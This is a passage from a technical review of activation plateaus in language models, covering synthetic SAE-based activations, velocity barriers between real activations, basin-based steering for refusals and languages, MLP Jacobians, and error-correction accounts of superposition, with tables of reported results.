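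Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations for GPT-2 small using three methods. Each method replaces the active latents of a real activation with others, keeping the original strengths. The simplest uses random replacements. The second uses latents that are active in text about as often as the ones they replace. The third also requires the replacements to have about the same angles to the strongest latent as the originals had.

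The first test moved real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the point where the output changed most steeply. It then compared the distribution of these points with the distribution for real targets. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

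| Target | Gap, by distance moved | Gap, by share of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector with matching covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Latents picked at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched by frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched by frequency and angle | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The third recipe is clearly the most realistic when measured by distance moved. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that an activation is more than a "bag" of latents, and that the relationships between latents matter. But the recipes place their targets at different distances from the starting point. When the experimenters divided every path into the same number of steps, random picking did slightly better than either of the careful recipes, although the paper's text describes the opposite ranking for this version. Much of the third recipe's advantage may therefore come from placing its targets at a realistic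 distance.

The second test, which bears more directly on plateaus, this time used the synthetic activations as starting points. The experimenters moved each one towards a random vector until the L2 distance after the last layer passed 20. Real activations could be moved farthest before crossing this threshold. Activations from the third recipe could be moved about as far as random vectors with matching covariance, and those from the second recipe less far. The paper describes the synthetic plateaus as "less pronounced" in one place and as lacking in another. The measurements support "less pronounced", since they record how soon the output crosses a threshold and not whether a plateau exists.

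As a control, Giglemiani and colleagues passed a real activation through the autoencoder and used the reconstruction as the starting point. The reconstruction had a plateau. Like the synthetic activations, it is a sum of latents, so such sums can have plateaus. This favours the view that the recipes chose the wrong combinations of latents over the view that the autoencoder found the wrong directions. However, a reconstruction lies close to the real activation it came from and could be inside that activation's stable region, in which case its plateau would be weak evidence about the latents.

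### Circles through activations

Finlayson and colleagues made the comparison in newer models, namely Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They probed each model with the circles described in the first section, which start at an activation x, turn towards a chosen direction and pass through −x at 180 degrees.

The speed of a block's output is how far the output moves per unit of angle. If a turn of one degree moves the output by 0.1 near x and by 0.4 near 90 degrees, the layers stretch the space around 90 degrees four times as much as the space around x, and x lies in a basin.

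They compared real activations with three kinds of synthetic ones:

- Norm-matched vectors point in random directions and have lengths distributed like those of real activations.
- Shuffled vectors take each coordinate from a different real activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but destroys the relationships between coordinates.
- Gaussian vectors come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, like the random vectors in the GPT-2 experiments.

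Speed along a circle through a single activation did not distinguish real activations from synthetic ones, at least for blocks of one layer. Shuffled and Gaussian vectors also lay in basins. This need not contradict the finding that random starting points in GPT-2 have no plateau, because the two experiments measure different things. A basin only has to be slower than its surroundings, whereas the GPT-2 experiments measured the size of the change after all the remaining layers. A point in the slowest part of its circle can still pass on a perturbation strongly enough to change the output.

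### Barriers between real activations

The difference appeared when the circle passed through two activations and the block contained several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Between two real activations the speed peaked, which means the layers pushed those activations apart. Finlayson and colleagues call this peak a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

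To measure how reliably the barrier separates real from synthetic activations, the experimenters scored 128 new real pairs and 128 synthetic pairs by barrier height, giving 0 to any pair in a shared basin. They summarised the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The AUROC of 0.938 means that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair about 94% of the time, counting ties as half.

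| Model | AUROC against Gaussian pairs | AUROC against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |

Distance is unlikely to explain these values. Gaussian imitations have the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so the average angle between two imitations is about the same as between two real activations. The imitations lack the finer structure of the real distribution, and the layers respond to that structure. The flat regions are thus less distinctive of real activations than the barriers between them. When the researchers mapped the space between three real activations in OLMo on a two-dimensional sphere, the basins were packed together within one hemisphere, with stretched strips between them.

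The change in an activation's length across a layer can help distinguish a single real activation from a synthetic one. A layer that adds a vector v to an activation x changes its squared length from ‖x‖² to ‖x‖² + 2x·v + ‖v‖². In a space with thousands of dimensions, an unrelated v is almost perpendicular to x, so x·v is close to zero and the result should be longer than x. Real activations grew moderately from layer to layer. Gaussian and shuffled activations shrank at many layers, which can only happen if the added vector points partly against them. At the best layer of each model, growth in length separated real from Gaussian activations with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997. At the worst layers, the AUROC was little better than chance, and in the last layer of Qwen it was slightly below chance, at 0.478.

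As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving unnatural activations into more natural regions. The measurement is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because two vectors can grow at the same rate in quite different regions of activation space.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced closer imitations than these in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, on one billion Llama activations. Its samples are nearly indistinguishable from real activations in plots of the two directions of greatest variation. They are also close to real activations by Fréchet distance, but this is a weak test here because it compares only means and covariances.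 Gaussian imitations match real activations on both by construction, and the barrier test still detects them.

Measuring the effect on the model's predictions is more informative. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations from Llama 8B with noise in equal proportions, used the diffusion model to denoise them, and put them back into Llama. This raised the language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. Running the barrier test on activations that the diffusion model generates from pure noise would show whether barriers follow from the overall distribution of activations or depend on something the diffusion model fails to capture.

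### Steering from one basin to another

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If each basin corresponds to a kind of output, steering should work by moving an activation across a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea first on refusals. They mapped the activation space of Llama 3 8B Instruct along the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Activations from refusals and ordinary answers lay in different basins.

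They then asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and moved the activation at the first token of the response into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and most of the later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. The usual steering method applies a weaker push at every token. This is a striking illustration on chosen prompts, but they report no success rate over a larger set.

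The language experiment used Llama 3.1 8B's average layer 16 activation for each language, computed from Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek. The difference between the English and Chinese averages is a steering vector that makes the model more likely to continue in Chinese. Maps along the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions showed a separate basin for each language. English, the main language of the training data, had the largest basin. Along the path from English to Chinese, activations in the English basin led to English tokens and those in the Chinese basin led to Chinese tokens.

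This suggests a way to choose how far to push each activation. A fixed strength may leave one activation short of the Chinese basin and carry another past it. The adaptive method finds the activation's current basin, then moves the activation to the deepest point of the next basin in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means that the output is already Chinese, the method doesn't move the activation. If there is no other basin, it uses the fixed strength, which happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

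The researchers chose the fixed strength that minimised non-Chinese outputs on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They then tested every method on 10,000 other Wikipedia tokens and on 10,000 tokens from the non-Wikipedia part of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

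| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned vector | 17.16 | 59.23 | 18.74 | 58.61 |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18 | 68.07 | 8.18 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive | 10.55 | 69.10 | 6.61 | 77.94 |
| Best strength for each token | 4.43 | 79.13 | 3.92 | 82.36 |

On FineWeb, which was not used for tuning, the adaptive method reduced non-Chinese outputs from 8.18% to 6.61% and raised Chinese outputs from 74.81% to 77.94%. The paper's introduction gives these as relative changes, a 19% reduction and a 4% increase. The absolute changes are 1.57 and 3.13 percentage points. The gains on Wikipedia were smaller, at 0.63 and 1.03 points, though all the differences are statistically significant.

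This is the best causal evidence that basins matter, since the researchers used the map of speeds to choose an intervention and it worked better. It does not fully isolate the effect of the basins, because any method that adjusts the strength for each token might beat a fixed strength, and some of the gain may come from leaving tokens alone when the output is already Chinese. A useful control would give each activation the strength computed for a different one. If the advantage disappeared, that would show it came from the position of each activation's own basin.

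Steering results also may not carry over to ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations away from the model's natural distribution. Such activations can engage mechanisms that are dormant on normal inputs. A steered activation may land in the Chinese basin and produce a Chinese token through a mechanism that the model never uses on Chinese text. The score also counts any Chinese token as a success, even if it doesn't continue the passage sensibly.

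For some of the experiments, including the maps of speed between English and Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues removed the context and left only the marker that begins a sequence. This isolates the effect of the MLP blocks, but in normal use the attention layers also bring in information from the preceding text. The growth in length around real activations looked similar when they restored the context. They also expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. Most of the pairs they tested were random and therefore dissimilar.

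The models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from different families, so differences in their AUROC values can't be used to infer an effect of size. Finlayson and colleagues also did not compare checkpoints. The barrier test would suit such a comparison because the experimenter can make new imitations from the real activations at each checkpoint. If training merely moved activations further apart, the imitations would move apart too. A rising AUROC would therefore be better evidence than a rising maximum slope that barriers form between real activations, because the maximum slope also changes with the length of the path.

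## How layers and MLP blocks sharpen the boundaries

Finlayson and colleagues found velocity barriers between pairs of activations after a block of several layers, so the stretching may build up from layer to layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim had looked for such a build-up in October 2025 in GPT-2 Large, a fully trained 36-layer model. They changed or disabled one part of the network at a time and checked whether the plateaus remained.

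They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". At the last position they patched in a series of blends of the two activations. The direction of the blend follows an arc from one activation to the other, and its length changes evenly along the way, which avoids the shortened midpoints of a straight path. If a and b are the activations that a later layer computes for the two original prompts, and x is what it computes for a blend, then the relative distance is

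‖x − a‖ / (‖x − a‖ + ‖x − b‖).

A value near 1 means that x is close to b, so a flat stretch at the top of this curve is a real second plateau. Janiak and colleagues' measure could not confirm this because it records only the distance from the first prompt's output. The new measure can still fail to show when x is far from the line between a and b. For example, if a is (0, 0) and b is (10, 0), the points (5, 0) and (5, 50) both score 0.5.

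Some pairs gave two plateaus with a jump between them, and others gave a nearly straight line. The same 36 layers produced both results, so passing through many layers is not enough to create a boundary along a path.

### Changing the number of layers

In the first experiment, Shinkle and Heimersheim patched at one early layer and recorded the curve at every later layer. Each successive layer made the ends a little flatter and the middle a little steeper, so no single layer creates the boundary all at once. The unembedding and the softmax are not the source either, since the step is already visible in the residual stream.

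The late layers might still produce most of the sharpening, so the next experiment kept the recording at the last layer and varied the layer of the patch. Earlier patches gave sharper boundaries. If only the late layers mattered, a patch halfway through the model would have given the same curve as one near the start. Each patch also spaces the points evenly along an arc between the two activations at that layer, which discards any bunching by earlier layers. The result fits the smoother curves that Janiak and colleagues got by patching Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer.

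Both experiments change which layers lie between the patch and the recording as well as how many there are. To separate the two, Shinkle and Heimersheim moved a window with a fixed number of layers through the model, then repeated this with windows of other lengths. Longer windows gave sharper boundaries. Plateaus formed even when the window was late in the model, so they don't depend on one particular stage of processing. But for a given length, early windows sharpened the boundary more than late ones, so the window's position matters as well as its length.

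One possible reason is that late layers change their input less. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. A layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which passes a small change through unchanged, plus a matrix for what the layer adds. In Llama, the size of the second matrix relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, and the other two models show the same pattern. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference between early and late windows in GPT-2 Large.

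### Freezing the attention and MLP blocks

Attention was a plausible source of plateaus because its softmax can turn a steady change in scores into a shift of nearly all of a head's weight from one token to another within a short stretch of the path.

To test this, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced each attention block's output with its average over all points on the path. Each attention block then added the same vector at every point, so any variation in the curve had to come from the patched activation and the MLP blocks. The curves changed little. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way and let attention vary, the plateaus disappeared.

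The plateaus therefore require variation in the MLP outputs but not in the attention outputs. Attention may still help determine where a boundary lies, because its frozen average delivers information from the earlier tokens to the MLP blocks. Freezing 36 MLP blocks also gives the attention layers sums that the model never produces on ordinary text, which could contribute to the loss of the plateaus. Freezing a few blocks at a time would be a gentler test. If the MLP blocks build the boundary gradually, it should soften a little more with each block frozen.

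Finlayson and colleagues report that they observed the effect in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and that feedforward layers (MLP blocks) are mainly responsible for it. This range of models makes the result less likely to be peculiar to GPT-2. The separate English and Chinese basins in Llama also suggest that the MLP blocks are responsible, because the basins appeared even with the context removed.

### Removing LayerNorm

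An MLP block in GPT-2 begins with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the input vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Freezing the block's output disables both LayerNorm and the GELU units that follow, so this test can't show which of them creates the plateaus.

LayerNorm could sharpen a boundary independently of the units, because it magnifies changes to short vectors. A perpendicular change of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 0.5 by about 11 degrees. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that near the boundary, the residual stream vector becomes shorter and LayerNorm's Jacobian is larger.

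They repeated the interpolation on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Baroni and colleagues had made the normalisation step linear by replacing the standard deviation, which differs for every activation, with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation steps one by one, starting with those in the MLP blocks, and trained the model between removals to let it recover. This took 600 training steps for GPT-2 Large. On held-out web text, the finished model's loss was 2.638, compared with 2.624 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

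The interpolation curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model, with slightly less sharp boundaries. Plateaus therefore do not require LayerNorm, at least in a model that could adapt to its absence during training. The only remaining nonlinearities are the GELU units and the softmax inside attention. Freezing the attention outputs would leave the GELU units as the only possible source of the plateaus.

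Despite this result, LayerNorm may still play a part in models that have it. The altered model did most of its learning with LayerNorm in place, and its MLP blocks may have since learned to do what LayerNorm did. The extra training encouraged something like this, because Baroni and colleagues penalised differences in the standard deviation between token positions just before the unembedding. A model trained from the start without normalisation might form its boundaries differently.

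Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that the slight drop in sharpness is damage from the removal, and that more training might repair it. Baroni and colleagues trained such models for longer and found that the gap in prediction loss stayed about the same. They didn't measure sharpness, but their result gives some reason to doubt that longer training would restore the original curve.

### How small stretches multiply

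Shinkle and Heimersheim then looked for a property of the MLP blocks that could produce the jump. At every point on the path, they computed the norm of each block's Jacobian, the summary of sensitivity from the first section. The norm peaked at the boundary, where the recorded activations also changed most from one blend to the next. More MLP units also switched on or off there.

Their explanation is that each MLP block is somewhat more sensitive somewhere between the two prompts than near either one. A layer that stretches the middle of the path pushes the points there apart, towards the two ends. The next layer stretches what remains in the middle again, and the sensitivities roughly multiply.

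An invented example with one dimension shows how far a small effect can go. Let 0 and 1 stand for the two prompts, and let every layer move a point at position x to

x − 0.0159·sin(2πx).

The two ends and the midpoint stay fixed. Each layer multiplies small distances by 1.1 around the midpoint and by 0.9 around the ends. The slope at the midpoint is 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2, after 15 layers and 1.1³¹, or about 19, after 31. A point that starts 40% of the way along the path is at about 20% after 15 layers and about 4% after 31. Together, the layers produce two plateaus with a sharp boundary between them, although each layer alone hardly bends the curve.

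In GPT-2 Large, the peak in the Jacobian is wide in the early layers and narrower in the later ones. The peak can narrow this way even if the later blocks don't have sharper boundaries. In the example, the layers are all identical, but each one leaves fewer of the original points near the middle, so the peak would narrow when plotted against position on the original path. Shinkle and Heimersheim give the same explanation. They simulated a stack of layers with the same shallow curve and obtained a shape much like the measured plateaus.

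### Whether the stretches act in the same direction

Sensitivities multiply exactly in one dimension, but GPT-2 Large's activations have 1,280 dimensions. A Jacobian's norm combines the sensitivity to changes in every direction, while the interpolation moves in only one direction at each point. For example, the Jacobian from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), has a norm of 3.3. It stretches a step in the first coordinate by a factor of about 3.2 but leaves the length of a step in the second unchanged. A peak in the norm could therefore come from directions that the path never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim acknowledge this and propose multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the path, which would measure the stretch along it.

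The residual connection adds a further complication, because an MLP block adds its output to the stream and doesn't replace it. If δ is a small change in the activation and J is the block's Jacobian, the change after the block is δ + Jδ. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives its squared length as

‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2δ·Jδ.

The last term depends on the angle between the original change, δ, and the change the block adds, Jδ. Suppose δ has length 1 and Jδ has length 0.5. Their sum has length 1.5 if they point the same way, about 1.1 if they are perpendicular, and 0.5 if they point in opposite directions. A block with a large Jacobian can therefore compress a path instead of stretching it.

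A similar problem arises between layers. Imagine two layers that each double distances in one direction and leave all others unchanged. If both layers stretch the same direction, together they stretch it by a factor of 4. If their directions are perpendicular, together they stretch no direction by more than a factor of 2. Multiplying the norms of the two Jacobians gives the same answer in both cases.

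Fernando and Guitchounts measured whether the directions into which one layer stretches its input most are also those to which the next layer is most sensitive. They compared the top 64 directions of each kind. In all three models, the overlap was at or near 0.016, the value expected for random directions. This counts against the simple idea that every layer amplifies the previous layer's output as strongly as it can.

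This result doesn't refute the multiplication argument, which needs only a modest stretch along the path in each layer. A direction stretched by a factor of 1.1 could easily fall outside the 64 strongest out of 4,096. Fernando and Guitchounts also computed their Jacobians at activations from real text, while the argument is about points between such activations. A direct test would follow the path's direction through the layers at the boundary. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) describes matrices that compare the leading directions of any two blocks' Jacobians, and an experimenter could calculate these matrices at a path's midpoint and ends.

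Other evidence also suggests that the effects of many layers compound. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama, the product responded appreciably in only about 7 directions, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. Most small changes to an early activation therefore affect the final one much less than changes in a few directions do. This would help explain why a random perturbation can leave the output almost unchanged, but the product describes the response only at a single point, so it can't be used to locate where the response would change along a path.

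### What depth can explain about model size

In the one-dimensional example, increasing the number of layers after the patch from 15 (as in OLMo-1B) to 31 (as in OLMo-7B) raises the maximum slope from 4.2 to 19. The table, which contains no measured values, extends the example to the depths of the Qwen2 models and to weaker stretches.

| Layers after the patch | Models with this depth | Slope if each layer stretches by 1.05 | By 1.08 | By 1.10 |
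|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | OLMo-1B | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 23 | Qwen2-0.5B | 3.1 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 27 | Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2-7B | 3.7 | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| 31 | OLMo-7B | 4.5 | 10.9 | 19.2 |

Depth could thus account for much of the difference between the two OLMo models. Comparing their slopes would test this explanation. If the layers of both models stretch equally, the slope in OLMo-7B should be roughly the square of the slope in OLMo-1B, since OLMo-7B has about twice as many layers after the patch. For example, a slope of 3 in the smaller model would imply a slope of about 10 in the larger one. A slope far from this prediction would mean that the layers of OLMo-7B stretch more or less, on average, than those of OLMo-1B.

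Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B are equally deep, so comparing their slopes would help test whether depth explains the trend, but Janiak and colleagues plot the slopes without printing their values. Nearly equal slopes would make depth the leading candidate for explaining the whole trend, while a clearly higher slope for the 7B model would mean that its width or some other property makes each layer more effective.

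The change needed in each layer could be small. In the table, raising the stretch per layer from 1.08 to 1.10 at a depth of 27 layers increases the slope from 8.0 to 13.1. A 2% difference in one layer could easily go unnoticed, so the cause is hard to find by inspecting single layers.

An experimenter could adapt the recording experiment in GPT-2 Large to separate the effect of depth from the other differences between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Patching OLMo-7B after its first layer and recording after its sixteenth would leave 15 layers in between, as many as follow the patch in OLMo-1B. If the two curves matched, the extra layers would explain the difference between the finished models. Even if depth were the cause, the match might not be perfect, because the first half of a deep network may compute something different from the whole of a shallow one.

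### What must change during training

Depth is fixed during training, so if the multiplication argument is right, the layers must learn to stretch the middle of the path more than its ends.

In the undergraduate thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, Nonaka (2026) tries to derive the effect of depth from continuity alone. A neural network is continuous, so for any tolerance around an output, there is a neighbourhood of the activation whose outputs all stay within that tolerance. Nonaka works backwards through the layers and suggests that more layers should produce larger plateaus. He points out that the reasoning applies equally to networks with random weights, and plans to add an account of training.

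Continuity guarantees that the neighbourhood exists, but not that it grows with depth. If every layer doubled all distances, the neighbourhood would halve with each added layer, and after ten layers it would be about a thousandth of its original size. Whether depth enlarges or shrinks a plateau depends on the weights. The nearly straight curves of the untrained OLMo models also show that depth without training isn't enough to enlarge a plateau.

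Fernando and Guitchounts provide some evidence of what changes by analysing OLMo 3 7B at random initialisation and at two later checkpoints. At initialisation, every layer after the first passes small changes in its input on nearly intact, and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are close to 1. A product of many factors close to 1 stays moderate, which fits the straight curves. By the end of pretraining, the early and middle layers have moved furthest from this state. The number of directions in which the whole stack responds appreciably falls from about 326 to about 42.

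Multiplication across layers may also explain why the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. If the stretch per layer rose from 1.08 to 1.10 in both models late in training, the slope would go from 3.2 to 4.2 in the smaller model and from 10.9 to 19.2 in the larger one. The plot for the smaller model would appear to level off while the plot for the larger one kept rising, even though the layers of both models were learning at the same rate.

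No one appears to have repeated the freezing and Jacobian experiments on a series of checkpoints. If the explanation is right, the stretch along the path should be nearly uniform at initialisation, then develop a peak in the MLP blocks as the boundary forms. If the boundary sharpened while the stretch in each block kept the same profile, something else would have to be the cause, such as a growing distance between the two activations at the patched layer.

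## Error correction as an explanation

The stretching in the MLP blocks may explain how a network produces flat regions, but not why training would favour them. One proposed reason is that the features in an activation interfere with one another. If later layers remove small amounts of interference before using the features, they will also remove most small changes an experimenter makes to the activation, and the output will have flat regions.

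### Interference between overlapping features

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a network nevertheless stores three features in a plane, in directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network records which features are present by adding up their directions. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Ideally, the result is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

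| Features present | Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interference is the difference between a reading and its ideal value. When one or two features are present, they can still be identified by their positive readings. When all three are present, the activation is the same as when none is, so the two cases can't be told apart. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

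No other arrangement of three directions in a plane has less overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a general lower limit on overlap. Among n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, at least one pair has a dot product of size √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. For three vectors in a plane, this limit is 1/2. When n is much larger than d, it is close to 1/√d, or about 0.033 in the 896 dimensions of Qwen2-0.5B.

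An overlap of 0.033 is harmless by itself, but each reading includes a contribution from every other feature present. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the interference at about √(k/d) for k features in random directions in d dimensions. With 20 features in 896 dimensions, the interference is typically about 0.15, positive or negative.

### How a threshold removes the interference

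A single reading with an error of 0.15 can still show whether a feature is present, but inexact readings become a problem when a layer computes with them and passes the results on. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, analysed this problem in networks built only from MLP layers, with features that are either present or absent. They showed that one layer can compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present, using far fewer units than there are pairs. However, the results contain small errors, which carry into the next layer's computation. If each layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six layers, and an absent feature could be read as present.

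Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with correction layers, which use a rounding function:

round(x) = 3·max(0, x − 1/3) − 3·max(0, x − 2/3)

The result is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, and it rises with a slope of 3 in between. Readings of 0.15 and 0.9 become exactly 0 and 1. The graph is already a plateau curve, with two flat ends and a steep middle.

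In the plane with three directions, rounding works when only feature 1 is present, because the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5 become 1, 0 and 0. It fails when features 1 and 2 are both present, because their readings of 0.5 stay at 0.5. A threshold can only remove interference that is smaller than the distance from the ideal reading to the threshold.

Rounding every feature separately would take two ReLU units per feature, and a network in superposition may have more features than units. The correction layer that Hänni and colleagues construct therefore shares units among features. Each feature that is present adds 1 or −1 to a small random set of sums. The layer rounds each sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, and the new reading of a feature is the average of the rounded sums in its set. Rounding removes the interference in each sum, and averaging limits the error when several features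 add to the same sum. A network d units wide that uses half of its layers only for error correction can then compute with about d^1.5 features through many layers, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming few features are present at once.

This proves that correction is sufficient for long computations in superposition, but not that trained networks need it, since the errors of an uncorrected network only "potentially" grow exponentially. Transformers also differ from the networks in the proof. Their MLP blocks add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so interference stays unless a block subtracts it. And if some features are continuous, rounding them would destroy information. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to binary features as a limitation and describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as "weak evidence" for error correction.

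### From thresholds to plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their GPT-2 experiments around this theory. They assumed that an activation contains about 100 of some 20,000 features, and that the model applies a threshold to each feature's reading, which is the activation's dot product with the feature direction. A random perturbation changes thousands of readings slightly, and nearly all of them stay on the flat part of the threshold. A perturbation along one feature puts the whole change into one reading, so it should cross the threshold sooner. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 0.036 with a given feature direction, so a perturbation along the feature changes its reading roughly 28 times as much as a random perturbation of the same length.

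One of their own checks fits this account poorly. When they fed random directions to a sparse autoencoder, the number of active latents ranged from 10 to 20,000 and was most often around 30. By this measure, many random perturbations are concentrated in few features. Heimersheim was unsure, though, whether the encoder is a suitable tool for this question.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, synthetic activations made from sparse combinations of latents had weaker plateaus than real activations. Separate thresholds for each feature would protect any sparse combination of features, even one that text never produces. So either the latents are not the features that the model corrects, or the correction depends on which features occur together.

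### Comparing two directions with their mixture

More specifically, the theory predicts that the model should be more sensitive to pushes along feature directions than along mixtures of them. If each feature has its own threshold, a push split between two features moves each one less, so it must be longer to cross either threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in June 2026, mainly in Gemma-2-9B.

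They took activations from 30 five-word-fragment passages of web text, rotated them at layer 2 and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median change over the 30 passages passes the threshold described in the first section. For directions d₁ and d₂, which they made perpendicular to each other and to the activation, they repeated the measurement along mixtures

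d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

where φ = 0 gives d₁, 45 degrees gives an even mixture and 90 degrees gives d₂.

The candidate features included 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 for languages and 9 for programming languages. The gender direction, for instance, is the average difference between activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A mixture of two directions can have a recognisable meaning. Steering Gemma towards both poverty and femininity made it complete "The other day I met someone who" with a passage about a homeless woman.

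To summarise the breaking angles, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assumed that the response depends on the sum

w₁|x₁|^p + w₂|x₂|^p

where x₁ and x₂ are the distances moved along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles along d₁ and d₂, the breaking angle α along a mixture then satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

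This is the equation of a superellipse, which is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. They fitted p to the measured angles for each pair of directions.

### Why the exponent matters

Suppose both directions are equally sensitive, with weights of 1. A move of length 1 along d₁ gives a sum of 1 for any p. A move of the same length along the even mixture goes 0.71 along each direction. At p = 2, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the two moves have the same effect. At p = 4, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a move along the mixture must be longer to have the same effect.

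With unequal weights, p = 2 allows some directions to be more sensitive than others. But the response is then a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't make every feature direction stand out when there are more features than dimensions. If all the axes are equally sensitive, no direction stands out. Otherwise, mixtures of the most sensitive directions have more effect than the least sensitive features. An exponent above 2 removes this limit. With an infinite exponent, the plateau ends only when movement along one of the directions reaches that direction's threshold.

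The size of the effect follows from the superellipse equation. If α₁ = α₂ and φ = 45 degrees, both terms are equal, and

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

At p = 2 the factor is 1. At p = 2.3 it is about 1.046, so the sine of the breaking angle is about 5% larger for the mixture than for each feature alone. If the plateau ends at 40 degrees along each feature, it ends at about 42 degrees along the mixture. Fully independent thresholds would make the sine 41% larger.

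The exponent p doesn't measure whether there is a plateau, because for any p the response could stay flat up to some value of the sum and then rise sharply. If p is 2, the plateau would be equally wide in all directions, after allowing for their sensitivities.

### The measured exponents

The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The last column applies the formula for an even mixture to the median.

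| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean | Median p | Increase in sine for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Average of random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

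PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which activations vary most. MELBO searches, without labels, for directions that change a later layer as much as possible. The MELBO result is the weakest of the three for candidate features, because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of the baselines. The search also selects directions that are more sensitive than their neighbours, which could push p above 2 wherever the response isn't quadratic, whether or not the directions are features.

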